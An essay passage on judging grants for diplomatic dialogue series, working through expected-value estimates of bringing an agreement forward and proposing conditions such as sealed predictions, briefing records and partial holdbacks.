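A supporter who puts the chance of success at 1% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% will reach opposite conclusions, even if they agree about everything else, and neither can point to a measurement. A run of 100 similar series without a success wouldn't refute the supporter, because if the true chance were 1% each time, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no successes. It would take about 300 failures to bring that below 5%, and there will never be 300 comparable series.

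A small chance of harm also matters. If the series has a 1% chance of bringing the agreement forward by a year and a 0.7% chance of causing a backlash that delays it by a year, the expected benefit falls from $10 million to $3 million, which is less than the cost. Even if the series is worth its cost, the money might do more elsewhere. If $5 million of verification research had a 2% chance of bringing the same agreement forward by a year, it would be worth $20 million, and the funder should choose it over the dialogue even if the supporter's 1% estimate is right.

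The value of the agreement is also a guess. If the yearly chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the dialogue would need a 5% chance of success to break even. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* estimates the cost-effectiveness of work to prevent conflict between major powers so that donors can compare it with other causes. Such an estimate is useful if it makes the guesses explicit, but multiplying them together doesn't make them more reliable.

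### What could a grant require?

Funders can measure the probability of some of the steps towards an earlier agreement, though not the final probability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an idea from the series reaches a negotiator, a 20% chance that the negotiator uses it, and a 15% chance that this brings the agreement forward by a year. Multiplying these gives 0.9%, which is enough to justify the series in the example. If records of briefings showed that only 5% of such ideas reached a negotiator, the final probability would fall to 0.15%, and the series would no longer be worth its cost.

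A funder could therefore make sealed predictions and briefing records a condition of its grants, and pay for outside forecasts itself. Open Philanthropy's $358,850 grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, for a project on warning signs of dangerous AI capabilities, is a precedent for buying forecasts.

The funder could hold back part of each grant until the evaluator had received these documents. It should pay that part whether or not the predictions came true. Otherwise, organisers would predict only what they were sure would happen. Conditional payment is already common. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made $428,000 of its 2025 recommendation for METR depend on matching donations.

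Both of the Packard Foundation's grants for the dialogues run for 12 months. The foundation therefore has regular chances to stop funding them, but there is little time for relationships formed there to influence a government. A four-year grant with a review after two years would let organisers invite the same people back and still give the funder a date for deciding whether to continue.

The records need some protection against wishful thinking or a foreign participant trying to mislead. Christian Ruhl, who leads Founders Pledge's work on global catastrophic risks, advises organisers to ask for evidence when participants make factual claims, and to tell policymakers when a claim lacks it. A funder could likewise ask for evidence when organisers claim to have influenced a government.
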